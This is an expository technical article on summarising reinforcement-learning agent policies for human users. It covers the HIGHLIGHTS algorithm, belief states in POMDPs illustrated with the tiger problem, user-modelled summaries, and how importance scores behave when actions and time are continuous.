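# Policy Summaries for Agents in Partially Observable and Continuous State Spaces

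## Policy summaries, states and beliefs

A policy summary is a short account, written or shown to a person called the user, of how an agent behaves across many situations. An agent here is any system that takes a series of actions towards some goal, such as a robotic vacuum cleaner, a poker bot or a program that recommends treatments to a doctor. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose those actions. The summary may consist of video clips, a diagram, a list of rules or a paragraph of text. Some authors prefer the term "strategy summary".

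People need policy summaries because policies are too large to read in full. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2018), in *Agent Strategy Summarization*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose decisions depend on speed, weather, road conditions, distances and the readings of cameras, lidar and radar. Nobody can check the car's response to every combination of these, and even an experienced driver has never thought about most of them, such as a tyre exploding on the car ahead. A summary presents a few situations, and the user infers the rest.

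### What a summary is for

Amir and colleagues had several uses in mind for policy summaries: choosing between interchangeable systems, such as two voice assistants; predicting what an agent will do, as a surgeon who works beside a surgical robot must; and deciding how much autonomy to grant an agent, which requires some idea of where it does well and where it does badly. These uses call for different summaries. For example, a buyer comparing two vacuum cleaners wants to see the rooms in which they behave differently. *I Don’t Think So* (Amitai and Amir, 2022) showed that methods that summarise each agent separately have limits for comparing agents.

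Most work on explaining agents has aimed to account for a single decision after the agent has made it. Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, use the example of a medical program to distinguish this kind of explanation from a policy summary. The explanation says why the program prescribed a particular drug to a particular patient. The summary shows how the program would treat patients in a range of conditions, and a doctor can study it before the program has treated anyone. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, calls an explanation of one choice of action "local" and an explanation of the whole policy "global".

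Some authors define "policy summary" more broadly than others. Amir and colleagues used the term only for accounts that show behaviour in selected scenarios, which they distinguished from displays of the decision-making model itself, such as a decision tree. Saulières also distinguishes summaries from readable substitutes for a policy. A broader definition that includes diagrams and rules as well as clips is more useful for agents that cannot observe the whole state of the world, because much of what users need to learn about these agents is stored in their memory and never appears on the screen.

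### The framework of 2018

Amir and colleagues divided the work of summarising into three components: selecting states, representing them for people, and building an interface.

Selection takes the agent's policy as input and returns a small, ranked set of states with the agent's action in each. The set should cover the states likely to interest the user, be short enough to review, fit the user's purpose and give some context, such as how often each state occurs. Selection can use the agent's own estimates, for example to find states where a wrong action could be catastrophic or where the estimates don't clearly favour one action. It can also use human judgement. One proposal was to give people a skeleton agent, have them program the strategy they would use themselves, and look at where their programs branch, since each branch marks a distinction that someone thought mattered.

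Representation concerns how to describe a state to a person. An investment agent may base a decision on current prices, short and long trends, and a range of political and financial events, but few users would divide up the market that way. The designer has to decide which raw states a user would regard as the same situation. The 2018 paper calls this a hard problem and leaves open how much prior events should count in distinguishing states. It suggests starting by questioning domain experts or by clustering raw states in which many strategies act alike.

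Prior events matter a great deal for agents with partial information. Two moments may look identical, but the agent may act differently in each because of what happened beforehand. A summary that merges these moments will mislead the user about at least one of them.

The form of a policy summary depends on the interface. Video suits a physical agent such as a home robot, while text rules may suit an agent that gives investment advice. Amir and colleagues wanted users to be able to steer the summary and ask about situations it leaves out, in their own language and without setting low-level parameters.

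For its selection methods, the 2019 version of the framework assumes that the agent models the world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent always sees the full state. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) still lists how to communicate a policy as an open question, and partial observability as one of the things that make it harder.

### States, policies and Q-values

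A Markov decision process (MDP) has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward function that gives the expected immediate reward. A state is everything about the world at one moment that matters for what happens next. The Markov property means that once the current state and action are known, earlier states don't help predict the next one.

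*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) uses the example of a corridor of four cells with a goal in the third. The state is the agent's cell number, and the actions are east and west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent in the opposite direction. A move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. If the agent can see its cell number, a sensible policy is easy to write out in full: go east in cells 1 and 2, and west in cell 4.

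The Q-value of an action is the total future reward to expect from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards. In the notation of MDPs,

$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V(s')$$

where $R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$, $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of arriving in state $s'$, $V(s')$ is the reward to expect from there on, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that reaching the goal pays 1 and ends the run, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. In cell 2 the Q-value of going east is then about 0.98 and that of going west about 0.81. In cell 1 the values are 0.87 and 0.79, so a mistake there costs less. The gap between the highest and the lowest Q-value at a state is its importance, by which Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, choose moments for a summary.

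### Hidden states, histories and beliefs

If the agent can see only whether it has reached the goal, cells 1, 2 and 4 look the same to it, and it can't use the policy above, which refers to cell numbers. The standard model here is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of observations, which are what the agent can perceive at one moment, and a function that gives the probability of each observation after each action and resulting state. Observations can be wrong as well as incomplete. For example, Kaelbling and colleagues describe an office robot that sometimes perceives a corridor as a corner.

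An agent that reacts only to its latest observation must take the same action in all three ordinary cells of the corridor. If that action is east, an agent in cell 4 will push against the wall until one of its moves misfires. Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman (1994), in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, point out that even the best policy of this kind can perform arbitrarily badly.

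So the agent has to use its history, the sequence of actions and observations so far. In the corridor, "no goal, east, no goal, east, no goal" is a history. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) defines a policy for a POMDP as a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. A policy written out in that form is too large to summarise, because histories grow longer at every step and the number of possible histories multiplies.

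A belief summarizes the agent's history as a probability distribution over the possible states, given everything the agent has done and observed. If the agent starts in one of the three ordinary cells with equal probability, its belief over cells 1 to 4 is (0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333). After one move east without reaching the goal, the belief is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second such move, it is (0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736), and cell 4 is now the most likely. If the agent's model of the world is correct, the belief contains all the information in the history about the current state. The agent needs more than the most likely cell because it also has to consider how uncertain it is. For example, a robot that is lost should look for a landmark or read a sign.

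The agent computes each new belief from the old one by Bayes' rule. If it held belief $b$, took action $a$ and received observation $o$, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}$$

The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent, taking into account every state it might have been in before. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of the observation if $s'$ is the true state, so states that fit the observation gain weight. Dividing by the overall probability of the observation makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The arithmetic is simple for four cells, but *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (Ahilan, 2023) notes that exact beliefs are computationally intractable for problems of any reasonable size, so agents use approximations or learned memories of the past instead.

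### The tiger problem

The best-known small POMDP has two hidden states. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a large reward behind the other. It can open the left door, open the right door or listen. In Kaelbling and colleagues' version, the reward is −1 for listening, +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. Listening identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a randomly chosen door.

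At the start the agent gives each side a probability of 0.50. Say that it listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in the formula leaves the probabilities as they were, and the new probability of "left" is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.50}{0.85 \times 0.50 + 0.15 \times 0.50} = 0.85$$

A second sound from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to $0.7225 / 0.745$, or about 0.97. A sound from the right would have brought it back to 0.50. Because the agent's hearing is equally accurate for both sides, its belief depends only on how many more times it has heard the tiger on one side than on the other.

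The rewards determine which action is best given these numbers. If the agent had a single decision left, listening would earn −1, and the expected reward for opening the door on the quieter side would be as follows.

| Extra sounds on one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Expected reward for opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
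| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

Opening a door is better than listening once the probability passes 0.90. The calculation changes with the number of decisions left. With two left, the best policy is to listen first, whatever the agent believes, because opening a door moves the tiger and leaves the agent with no information for its last decision. If the game continues indefinitely with discounted rewards, an agent that starts with no information should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, and then open the opposite door.

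A summary of this agent might include two clips in which a growl comes from the left. In the first, the agent opens the right-hand door, and in the second it listens again. It acts differently because its belief that the tiger is on the left is 0.97 in the first clip and 0.85 in the second. A user who sees only the clips will conclude that the agent is erratic, because the picture doesn't show this belief. Showing the tiger's true location would not help, since it may well be on the left both times.

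The two-sounds rule also shows that an agent can sometimes act well without computing any probabilities. Here it needs only a tally, which it can keep with a finite-state controller, a policy with a finite number of memory nodes. Cassandra and colleagues draw a five-node controller for the tiger problem. Three nodes are for listening, and they represent equal counts, one extra sound on the left, and one extra sound on the right. The other two are for opening the doors. Each sound moves the agent along an arrow to the next node.

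Conventions differ slightly on what determines the action. In *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026), the node alone determines it, and the observation then selects the next node. Azeem and colleagues let the node and observation determine the action together, which tends to require fewer nodes. Their example is a mouse in a maze, where the mouse senses only the walls around its own cell. Its controller switches between tables of moves, and each table assigns an action to every pattern of walls.

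For the tiger problem, a controller is very nearly a ready-made summary, but two things limit how far this carries over to other problems. First, the size of a problem does not predict the size of its best controller. If hearing is right only 65% of the time, the tiger agent needs five more sounds from one side than the other before opening a door, which brings its belief to about 0.96. The controller then needs many more nodes to keep count. Second, a small diagram may hide large tables. Azeem and colleagues observe that an arrow between two nodes often stands for an enormous set of observations, so the user can see that the agent switches nodes but not why.

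### Why hidden states bring continuous quantities with them

The tiger problem has only two states, three actions and two possible sounds, but its possible beliefs cannot all be listed. One number, the probability that the tiger is on the left, describes a belief completely, and it can take any value from 0 to 1. With three hidden states, a belief takes two numbers, and the possible beliefs form a triangle. A problem with a thousand states needs 999 numbers for each belief.

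An agent that hears correctly 85% of the time and starts with even odds can only reach beliefs of 0.50, 0.85, 0.97 and so on, along with their complements. A different starting belief or a slightly lower hearing accuracy gives a different set, and the policy has to supply an action for every belief in all of these sets. Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly treat a POMDP as a "belief MDP", an ordinary MDP in which each belief counts as a state. This removes partial observability but makes the state space continuous. A summary method that depends on listing states, or on meeting the same state many times, therefore has the same trouble with the tiger's two doors as with the position and speed of a car.

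A policy over a continuum of beliefs can sometimes be summarised briefly. For any fixed number of remaining decisions, the space of beliefs divides into finitely many regions, each with a single best plan. In the tiger problem with one decision remaining, there are three regions: the agent opens the left door if the probability that the tiger is behind it is below 0.10, opens the right door if that probability is above 0.90, and listens in between. If the number of decisions is unlimited, there can be infinitely many regions. A controller can give an even shorter summary. Cassandra and colleagues describe a grid of sixteen cells in which the agent recognises only the goal, in the bottom right-hand corner. The best controller alternates between two nodes, "down" and "right". The agent's belief is different each time it returns to "down", so a user who learns the two nodes can predict every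 move without learning anything about where the agent believes it is.

If the hidden state is continuous, the belief becomes a probability density. Engineers often track a robot's position with a Kalman filter, which reduces this density to a centre and an ellipse of uncertainty around it. The ellipse is easy to draw on a map, but it fails for the office robot of Kaelbling and colleagues, which may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth or the seventh floor.

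Three parts of a problem can be continuous, and each causes a different difficulty for a summary. States are continuous when they include quantities such as position, speed or temperature. The agent may then never visit exactly the same state twice, so someone has to decide which states are close enough to count as one. A thermostat, for example, has a continuous state, the temperature, but only two actions, on and off.

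Actions are continuous when the agent sets a quantity instead of choosing from a list. In a racing simulator that Saulières discusses, an action combines steering, acceleration, braking and gear. To imitate a driving agent in this simulator with decision trees, researchers had to split each action into one-dimensional problems and divide the continuous ranges into steps. Continuous actions also make Q-values harder to use, because there is no longer a finite list of them to search for the highest and lowest.

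Time is continuous when the agent can change its action at any instant. All the definitions above assume discrete steps, in which the agent acts and the world then responds. Driving a car has no such steps, so a summary built from moments of driving needs a rule for when each moment begins and how long it lasts.

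## HIGHLIGHTS, a summary made of important moments

HIGHLIGHTS is an algorithm that runs an agent in simulation and keeps a few short clips of the moments when the agent's choice of action mattered most. Amir and Amir built it because whole runs are long and much of what happens in them is dull (a self-driving car may spend an hour in a traffic jam), so people may stop watching before they see anything revealing. They modeled it on the videos that sports scouting agencies cut from a player's matches, but they wanted to include the agent's failures as well as its successes.

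HIGHLIGHTS assumes a Markov decision process, but researchers have since used it outside that setting. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) used HIGHLIGHTS clips as the baseline for agents that see only part of a grid.

### How the algorithm chooses clips

A state is important if a bad choice there would cost the agent a lot of future reward:

$$I(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

The approach to a motorway exit, for example, scores high because a driver who misses the exit loses a lot of time. A turning in a city scores low if the next turning gets the driver there just as fast. Amir and Amir borrowed the measure from research on agents that teach other agents, where it helps to decide when advice is worth giving.

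With the settings that they used, the algorithm works as follows.

1. Run the agent and keep its latest 40 states and actions in a buffer.
2. At every step, compute the importance of the current state from the agent's own Q-values.
3. If the summary has fewer than five clips, give this state a clip. If it already has five, do so only when the state is more important than the least important one in the summary, and drop that one.
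4. Let the run continue for ten more steps, then save the buffer as the clip. It now holds 29 steps before the chosen state, the state itself and ten steps after it.
5. Ignore the next 50 states after each chosen one, so that clips don't overlap.
6. Stop after 50 simulated games.

The user watches 200 steps in all, however long the agent has been playing. Because HIGHLIGHTS chooses clips during the run, a fairly important state can keep a more important one a few steps later out of the summary. This probably matters little over 50 games, since similar moments recur.

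If the most important moments of a game are all alike, the five clips may all show the same thing. Amir and Amir therefore wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, that changes the comparison in step 3. It compares the new state with the most similar state in the summary and replaces that state's clip if the new state is more important. A clip of moderate importance can stay in the summary as long as nothing more important resembles it. The designer has to supply the measure of similarity, for example the straight-line distance between two states' lists of features.

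### The Pac-Man experiments

Amir and Amir trained three agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, one for 200 games, one for 400 and one for 2,000. The agents scored 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points on average. People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk then watched summaries of two agents side by side and chose the agent they would want to play on their behalf. The same method produced both summaries, and neither showed the score. Each correct choice earned the participant ten cents.

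The first experiment, with 40 people, compared HIGHLIGHTS with two simpler summaries, one made of the first five clips of a run and the other of five random clips. The second, with 48 people, added HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and dropped the summary made of opening clips. Each odds ratio below is the odds of choosing the better agent with the first method divided by the odds with the other.

| Comparison | People | Odds ratio |
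|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 40 | 12.09 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, repeated | 48 | 3.06 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, two weakest agents only | 48 | 4.2 |

Amir and Amir follow a convention in which a ratio between 1.5 and 3 is a small effect and a ratio above 5 is a large one. So the method's summaries did far better than clips from the start of a run, but only modestly better than random clips. In the first experiment, their lead over random clips was significant only for the choice between the 400-game and the 2,000-game agent. The opening clips misled people about the easiest pair, apparently because the best agent took more risks early and looked as if it would soon die. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on the basic version only for the two weakest agents,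 which were the hardest pair to tell apart. Participants who got that pair right often mentioned a clip in which the ghosts caught the 200-game agent.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the 400-game and 2,000-game agents in the first experiment, they chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that viewers find a short summary sufficient because they don't know what it leaves out.

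The experiments tested whether people could pick the stronger of two agents. They did not test whether people could predict what an agent would do next, which Amir and Amir suggest as a measure for later work. The game also suited the method because viewers could see the whole maze, with every ghost and pellet. The agents computed their Q-values from seven features rather than from the picture, but little that mattered was hidden from viewers.

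Amir and Amir list several weaknesses of HIGHLIGHTS. The formula uses the worst available action, which may be one that no agent would consider when there are many actions. A badly trained agent has inaccurate Q-values, so it may fail to identify the moments that a person would think important. The summary also doesn't show how often each situation occurs, so one dramatic clip can influence viewers too much. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, kept the original formula for a driving agent, but for Pac-Man they measured the gap between the best and second-best actions.

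### States chosen for a modelled user

HIGHLIGHTS ranks states by what is at stake for the agent and leaves it to the viewer to work out the rest of the policy. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, began with the viewer instead. They looked for the examples from which a person could best reconstruct what the agent does everywhere else:

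$$\max_{T}\ \rho\big(\hat{\pi}(T,M),\,\pi^*\big) \quad \text{subject to } |T| = k$$

Here $T$ is a set of $k$ states with the agent's action in each, $\pi^*$ is the agent's policy, $M$ is a model of how a person generalises from examples, $\hat{\pi}(T,M)$ is the policy that a person modelled by $M$ would infer from $T$, and $\rho$ measures how similar the two policies are.

Lage and colleagues tried two candidates for $M$. In inverse reinforcement learning, the user infers the agent's goal and works out how to reach it from any other state. In imitation learning, the user finds the most similar example and expects the same action, without considering goals. Each model produces a different summary of the same agent. The reward-based summary consists of short runs that together rule out as many rival reward functions as possible. The imitation-based summary consists of single states, added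 one at a time to leave the fewest wrong guesses about the agent's actions in other states.

In simulations, Lage and colleagues gave each summary to both modelled users, and a user's predictions could be much less accurate when the summary was made for the other user. One domain was a grid of coloured tiles in which each colour carries a reward. With a summary made for a user who infers rewards, that user predicted 91% of the remaining actions correctly, while a user who imitates predicted 24%. In a simulator of HIV treatment, with a summary made for imitation, the imitator predicted 89% correctly and the user who infers rewards 44%. The researchers had selected these summaries for their next experiment because they showed the effect of a mismatch. Accuracy did not always drop, and in a small Pac-Man game the user who infers rewards did about as well with either summary.

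They then showed these grid and HIV summaries to 147 people and asked each person to predict nine of the agent's actions. In the HIV domain, 78% of participants described some form of imitation and only one described inferring a goal. People who saw the imitation summary predicted 45% of the actions correctly, compared with 33% for the reward-based summary and 25% for guessing. In the grid, the type of summary made almost no difference (38% and 37%, compared with 20% for guessing), but accuracy varied with how people reasoned. The 20 who described inferring a goal got 66% right, and the 11 who described imitating got 27%. Participants weren't assigned to these two groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

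Assuming the wrong kind of user made people do 12 percentage points worse in one domain and no measurably worse in the other, a much smaller effect than the simulations suggest. This is partly because people used features that neither model contained. Some participants in the grid decided that the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, even though they had read that it acted on tile colour alone.

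More recent work lets the model of the user change as the user learns. A paper on policy summarisation in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) treats the user as a Bayesian learner and chooses demonstrations based on the user's current beliefs about the agent's rewards. These are the user's beliefs about the agent, not the agent's beliefs about the world.

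### The tiger problem in clips

Clips of important moments work if the picture shows what the agent responds to, if each Q-value belongs to a state that the viewer can see, if moments that look alike are alike, and if people can infer the rest of the policy from a few examples. Lage and colleagues tested the last condition. The other three hold well enough in Pac-Man but fail in the tiger problem, where the agent listens at two closed doors until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other and then opens the opposite door.

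It is unclear what the algorithm should score. It could score the true state, since the simulator tracks where the tiger is. If only immediate reward counts, the best action in that state is to open the safe door, for +10, and the worst is to open the tiger's door, for −100, so the gap is 110 at every step of every game. HIGHLIGHTS replaces a clip only when a new state scores higher, so it would never replace any, and the user would get five clips from the start of the run. That is much the same as the baseline that did worst in the Pac-Man study. Scoring the picture would be no better, because there is only one picture and every step would get the same score.

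That leaves the agent's belief. The table gives the immediate rewards to expect at each belief that the agent reaches.

| Extra growls on one side | Probability that the tiger is there | Best action | Worst action | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | listen, −1 | open either door, −45 | 44 |
| 1 | 0.85 | listen, −1 | open the tiger's likely door, −83.5 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | open the other door, +6.7 | open the tiger's likely door, −96.7 | 103.4 |

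Full Q-values, which include all later rewards, give the same ranking. With a discount factor of 0.95, the gaps are about 46, 87 and 103.

The agent opens a door only at the third of these beliefs, which has the largest gap. After enough games, all five clips therefore centre on door openings rather than on the listening that justified them. The formula's designers intended this, since a mistake there loses the most reward. But the agent learned where to go at moments with smaller gaps, and every frame before the opening shows the same two closed doors. The agent spends about 73% of its steps listening, but a user who sees only the chosen frames would naturally conclude that it opens a door whenever it comes to a pair of them, sometimes the left and sometimes the right.

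HIGHLIGHTS-DIV doesn't help if it compares pictures, because the distance between any two of them is zero. Choosing better examples, as Lage and colleagues do, doesn't help either. Their modelled users infer a rule that maps what they see to an action. With a single picture, the best such rule is "always listen", which is right 73% of the time whatever the summary contains, while a user who counts growls would be right every time.

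### How much the surrounding steps help

HIGHLIGHTS shows clips rather than single frames. Amir and Amir added the neighbouring steps because an action may mean little without them. The added steps help in the tiger problem. The agent listens 2.7 times on average before it opens a door, so the 29 steps before the chosen moment usually cover seven or eight complete rounds. If the clip has sound or a caption for each growl, it contains all the evidence the agent had, and an attentive viewer could work out the two-growl rule from it.

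To follow clips of the tiger problem, a viewer has to hear the growls and know that the tiger may move after each door is opened. Amir and Amir presented their Pac-Man clips as GIF files, which are silent. Clips of the doors in the same format would leave out the growls, the only observations that matter. The count of growls starts again from zero after each opening, and a viewer who doesn't know this will carry growls over from one round to the next and find the agent inconsistent.

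Clips are more likely to leave out relevant context when the evidence is weaker. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, it needs a lead of five growls and listens about 15 times on average before opening a door. In about one in eleven rounds, it listens more than 29 times, and the clip starts after some of the relevant growls. A viewer may then count a lead of only three before the agent opens the door, and learn the wrong threshold.

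A single decisive observation can come long before the decision it explains. Suppose a delivery robot reads a notice at the entrance of a building saying that the east lift is out of order, drives along corridors for 200 steps and then takes the west lift. A 40-step clip shows the robot passing one lift and taking another. The viewer has no reason to suspect a notice and will probably conclude that the robot prefers the west lift. Five clips long enough to include the notice would total well over 1,000 steps, most of them in corridors. Amir and colleagues asked in 2018 how to give people enough context without overwhelming them with details. When the state is hidden, no fixed number of steps is enough, because the observation can come any number of steps before the decision.

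Summaries made of single states leave out even the nearby steps. Saulières treats them as a separate family, and Septon and colleagues used a single-state version of HIGHLIGHTS for part of their study. They wanted to show the rewards that the agent expected from each action as bars beside the picture. The bars change at every step, so the researchers replaced the clips with still images. That is reasonable when one frame shows most of what the agent knows, as in Pac-Man, but a still image of the doors in the tiger problem gives the user no useful information.

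### Scoring beliefs and showing them

The obvious fix is to treat the belief as the state throughout, both when computing importance, as in the table, and when drawing the screen. For the tiger problem, one bar showing the probability that the tiger is on the left is enough. A clip of the agent opening a door with the bar at 0.97 would no longer seem to contradict a clip of it listening with the bar at 0.85, even to a user who hadn't heard any growls. A similar display would help with the delivery robot, where a line reading "east lift working: 0.02" can replace a notice from 200 steps earlier.

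Showing the belief still leaves open which moments to show. The user needs an example at a belief of 0.85 to learn that one growl is not enough to open a door, but importance ranks every door opening above it. Measuring the gap between the best and second-best actions, as Septon and colleagues did in Pac-Man, changes the ranking but does not solve the problem. In immediate rewards, that gap is 44 at even odds, 7.7 at a door opening and 5.5 after a single growl. The summary would then show only a completely uncertain agent listening, which users could already have guessed.

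HIGHLIGHTS-DIV with a distance between beliefs does somewhat better, since it can keep both a moment at 0.50 and an opening at 0.97. But what it keeps depends on the order of events. If the summary already contains an opening at 0.97 and nothing at 0.85, a new moment at 0.85 is left out because it is closest to that opening and has a smaller gap.

Other ways of choosing moments look more promising here. In *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Luss, Dhurandhar and Liu (2022) look for states that many of the policy's likely paths run through, whether or not much depends on the action there. In a grid of four rooms, their method picks out the doorways, and they report that such states helped people understand the policy better. Every round of the tiger problem passes through a lead of one growl, so a similar method applied to beliefs might select it. In *Interestingness Elements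 for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Sequeira and Gervasio (2019) built clips around several kinds of moment. Their user study found that this variety was crucial for people to judge an agent's strengths and limitations correctly. Neither method was designed for beliefs, but both suggest that a large gap should not be the only reason to include a moment in a summary.

No published study seems to have tested a summary that both scores an agent's beliefs and displays them. The closest evidence covers only parts of the idea. Septon and colleagues found that reward bars helped people identify an agent's preferences more than the choice of states did, so people can use an internal quantity shown beside the picture. The robots in *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) used a POMDP to form their beliefs, and some told their human partners how confident they were, but only about one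 location at a time and not as part of a summary. A first experiment on the tiger problem would be inexpensive. One group would watch clips with growls, another would watch the same clips with a bar showing the agent's belief, and both would predict the agent's action after leads of one and two growls.

The display is harder to design for larger problems. Nobody can take in a belief over a thousand positions from a row of bars, so someone has to choose which few probabilities, or combinations of them, to show the user. The repair also requires an agent that computes a belief. If a neural network stores its memory as an unlabelled list of numbers, someone has to work out what those numbers stand for before drawing any bars.

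## Choosing moments when actions and time are continuous

HIGHLIGHTS scores a moment by subtracting the lowest Q-value from the highest, which is easy when an agent picks one of a few actions at each step. But a car's steering can take any value within a range. The designer chooses that range, the units, and how often the agent sets the steering. Each of these choices can change which moments score highest, even if the car drives exactly the same way.

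### Scores that change when the agent doesn't

Suppose that the Q-value falls with the square of the distance from the best action $a^*$:

$$Q(s,a) = -k\,(a-a^*)^2$$

The constant $k$ sets how bad an error is. If the best action is 0 and the designer allows actions from −1 to 1, the worst actions lie at the two ends and the importance of the state is $k$. If the designer allows actions from −2 to 2, the importance is $4k$, even though the agent still chooses 0 and a viewer would see no difference.

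The factor by which a score grows depends on where the best action lies, so the ranking of moments can change. For example, a car on a wide bend might have $k = 1$ and a best steering of 0.9, while the same car on a narrow bridge has $k = 2$ and a best steering of 0. A small steering error does twice as much harm on the bridge as on the bend.

| Allowed steering | Importance of the bend | Importance of the bridge |
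|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 3.6 | 2 |
| −2 to 2 | 8.4 | 8 |
| −3 to 3 | 15.2 | 18 |

A one-clip summary would show the bend with the first two ranges and the bridge with the third. The gap between the best and second-best actions, which Septon and colleagues measured in Pac-Man, is not useful here. On a continuous scale, another action is always arbitrarily close to the best, so the gap is zero everywhere.

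The lowest Q-value is probably also the least accurate. A competent agent seldom steers as badly as it can, so a neural network that estimates its Q-values has few examples of terrible steering to learn from. A designer could instead ask how much reward the agent would lose from a small fixed error, such as one degree of steering. In the formula above, that loss is the same for every range, and it depends only on Q-values near the actions the agent actually takes.

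Another common score, entropy, doesn't require Q-values. It is low when the agent strongly prefers a few actions, which suggests that the choice matters, and high when the agent picks almost at random. With four discrete actions, it ranges from 0 to ln 4, or about 1.4 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). A continuous action has a probability density $p$ instead of a list of probabilities, and its entropy is $-\int p(a)\ln p(a)\,da$. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the entropy is about $\ln\sigma + 1.42$, which depends on the units of $\sigma$.

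Suppose a robot arm chooses how far to move, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The entropy is −0.9 if distance is measured in metres and 3.7 if it is measured in centimetres. The change of units adds ln 100, about 4.6 nats, in every state. A rule that selects states with an entropy below zero would therefore accept any standard deviation under 24 centimetres when working in metres, but only those under 2.4 millimetres when working in centimetres. Selecting the tenth of states with the lowest entropy avoids this problem, because the change of units doesn't affect their ranking. However, changes that stretch the scale unevenly can still reorder the states. An example is describing a car's action by its stopping distance, which grows roughly with the square of speed, instead of its target speed.

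The third difficulty comes from time. Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, consider an agent that acts 50 times a second instead of 10. Each action then lasts a fifth as long and makes about a fifth of the difference. They write the Q-value as

$$Q_{\delta t}(s,a) = V_{\delta t}(s) + \delta t\,A_{\delta t}(s,a)$$

where $\delta t$ is the length of a step, $V$ is the reward to expect from the state under the agent's policy, and $A$ is the advantage of action $a$ over the agent's own choice, per unit of time. They proved that $V$ and $A$ both settle to fixed values as the steps shrink. The last term therefore vanishes, all the Q-values at a state approach $V$, and the gap between the best and the worst tends to zero.

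If the worst steering loses 5 points of reward per second, the gap in Q-values is about 0.5 at 10 decisions a second, 0.1 at 50 and 0.005 at 1,000. With exact Q-values, a designer could divide by $\delta t$ to recover the 5. Learned Q-values contain errors, though, and dividing by $\delta t$ would enlarge those too. An error of 0.2 would hide the gap at 50 and 1,000 decisions a second, but not at 10. Tallec and colleagues trained networks to estimate $V$ and $A$ separately. Their agents performed similarly over a wide range of step lengths, while two standard methods that learn Q-values collapsed when the steps were short.

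Those experiments were about training, not summaries, but the gap in $A$ looks like a better score than the gap in $Q$ because it measures the reward lost per second of acting badly. The proof assumes that value changes smoothly from one state to the next. That assumption fails at the edge of a cliff, where a single short step can still matter a great deal.

Settings counted in steps need converting too when the decision rate changes. A 40-step HIGHLIGHTS clip lasts four seconds at 10 decisions a second, but only 0.8 seconds at 50. The 50-step interval that the algorithm skips after each chosen moment falls from five seconds to one, so all five clips could come from a single long swerve.

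### Critical states

Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, looked for states in which a few actions are much better than all the rest. They offered two tests for such a "critical state". In the first, the entropy of the agent's actions must fall below a threshold $t$. The second compares the best action with the average one:

$$\max_a Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_a Q(s,a) > t$$

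where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. The average gives the single worst action less influence, but the range of actions still matters. Averaged over the whole range, the bend and the bridge score 1.1 and 0.7 when steering runs from −1 to 1, and 2.1 and 2.7 when it runs from −2 to 2.

An ordinary agent may act almost deterministically everywhere, which would make every state look critical under these tests. Huang and colleagues used Soft Actor-Critic, a training method that also rewards an agent for acting at random, so that it learns to be decisive only where its choice affects the outcome. Even so, they found entropy less reliable than Q-values, because a policy can exploit features of the simulator such as clipping. For example, if a simulator treats every steering command above 1 as exactly 1, an agent can produce high entropy by spreading its commands widely above 1 and still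 turn the wheel fully every time.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that overtakes slower traffic. The agent controlled only the change in steering angle, a continuous number from −1 to 1, but to score states they divided that range into 200 actions. This works for one quantity, but the same grid for three quantities would have eight million combinations. From 10,000 steps of driving they kept the most critical tenth, sorted those states into ten clusters and showed people the most critical state in each. Keeping a fixed fraction avoids the need for a threshold, but it also means that every agent gets ten critical states, even an agent for which little is at stake in any state.

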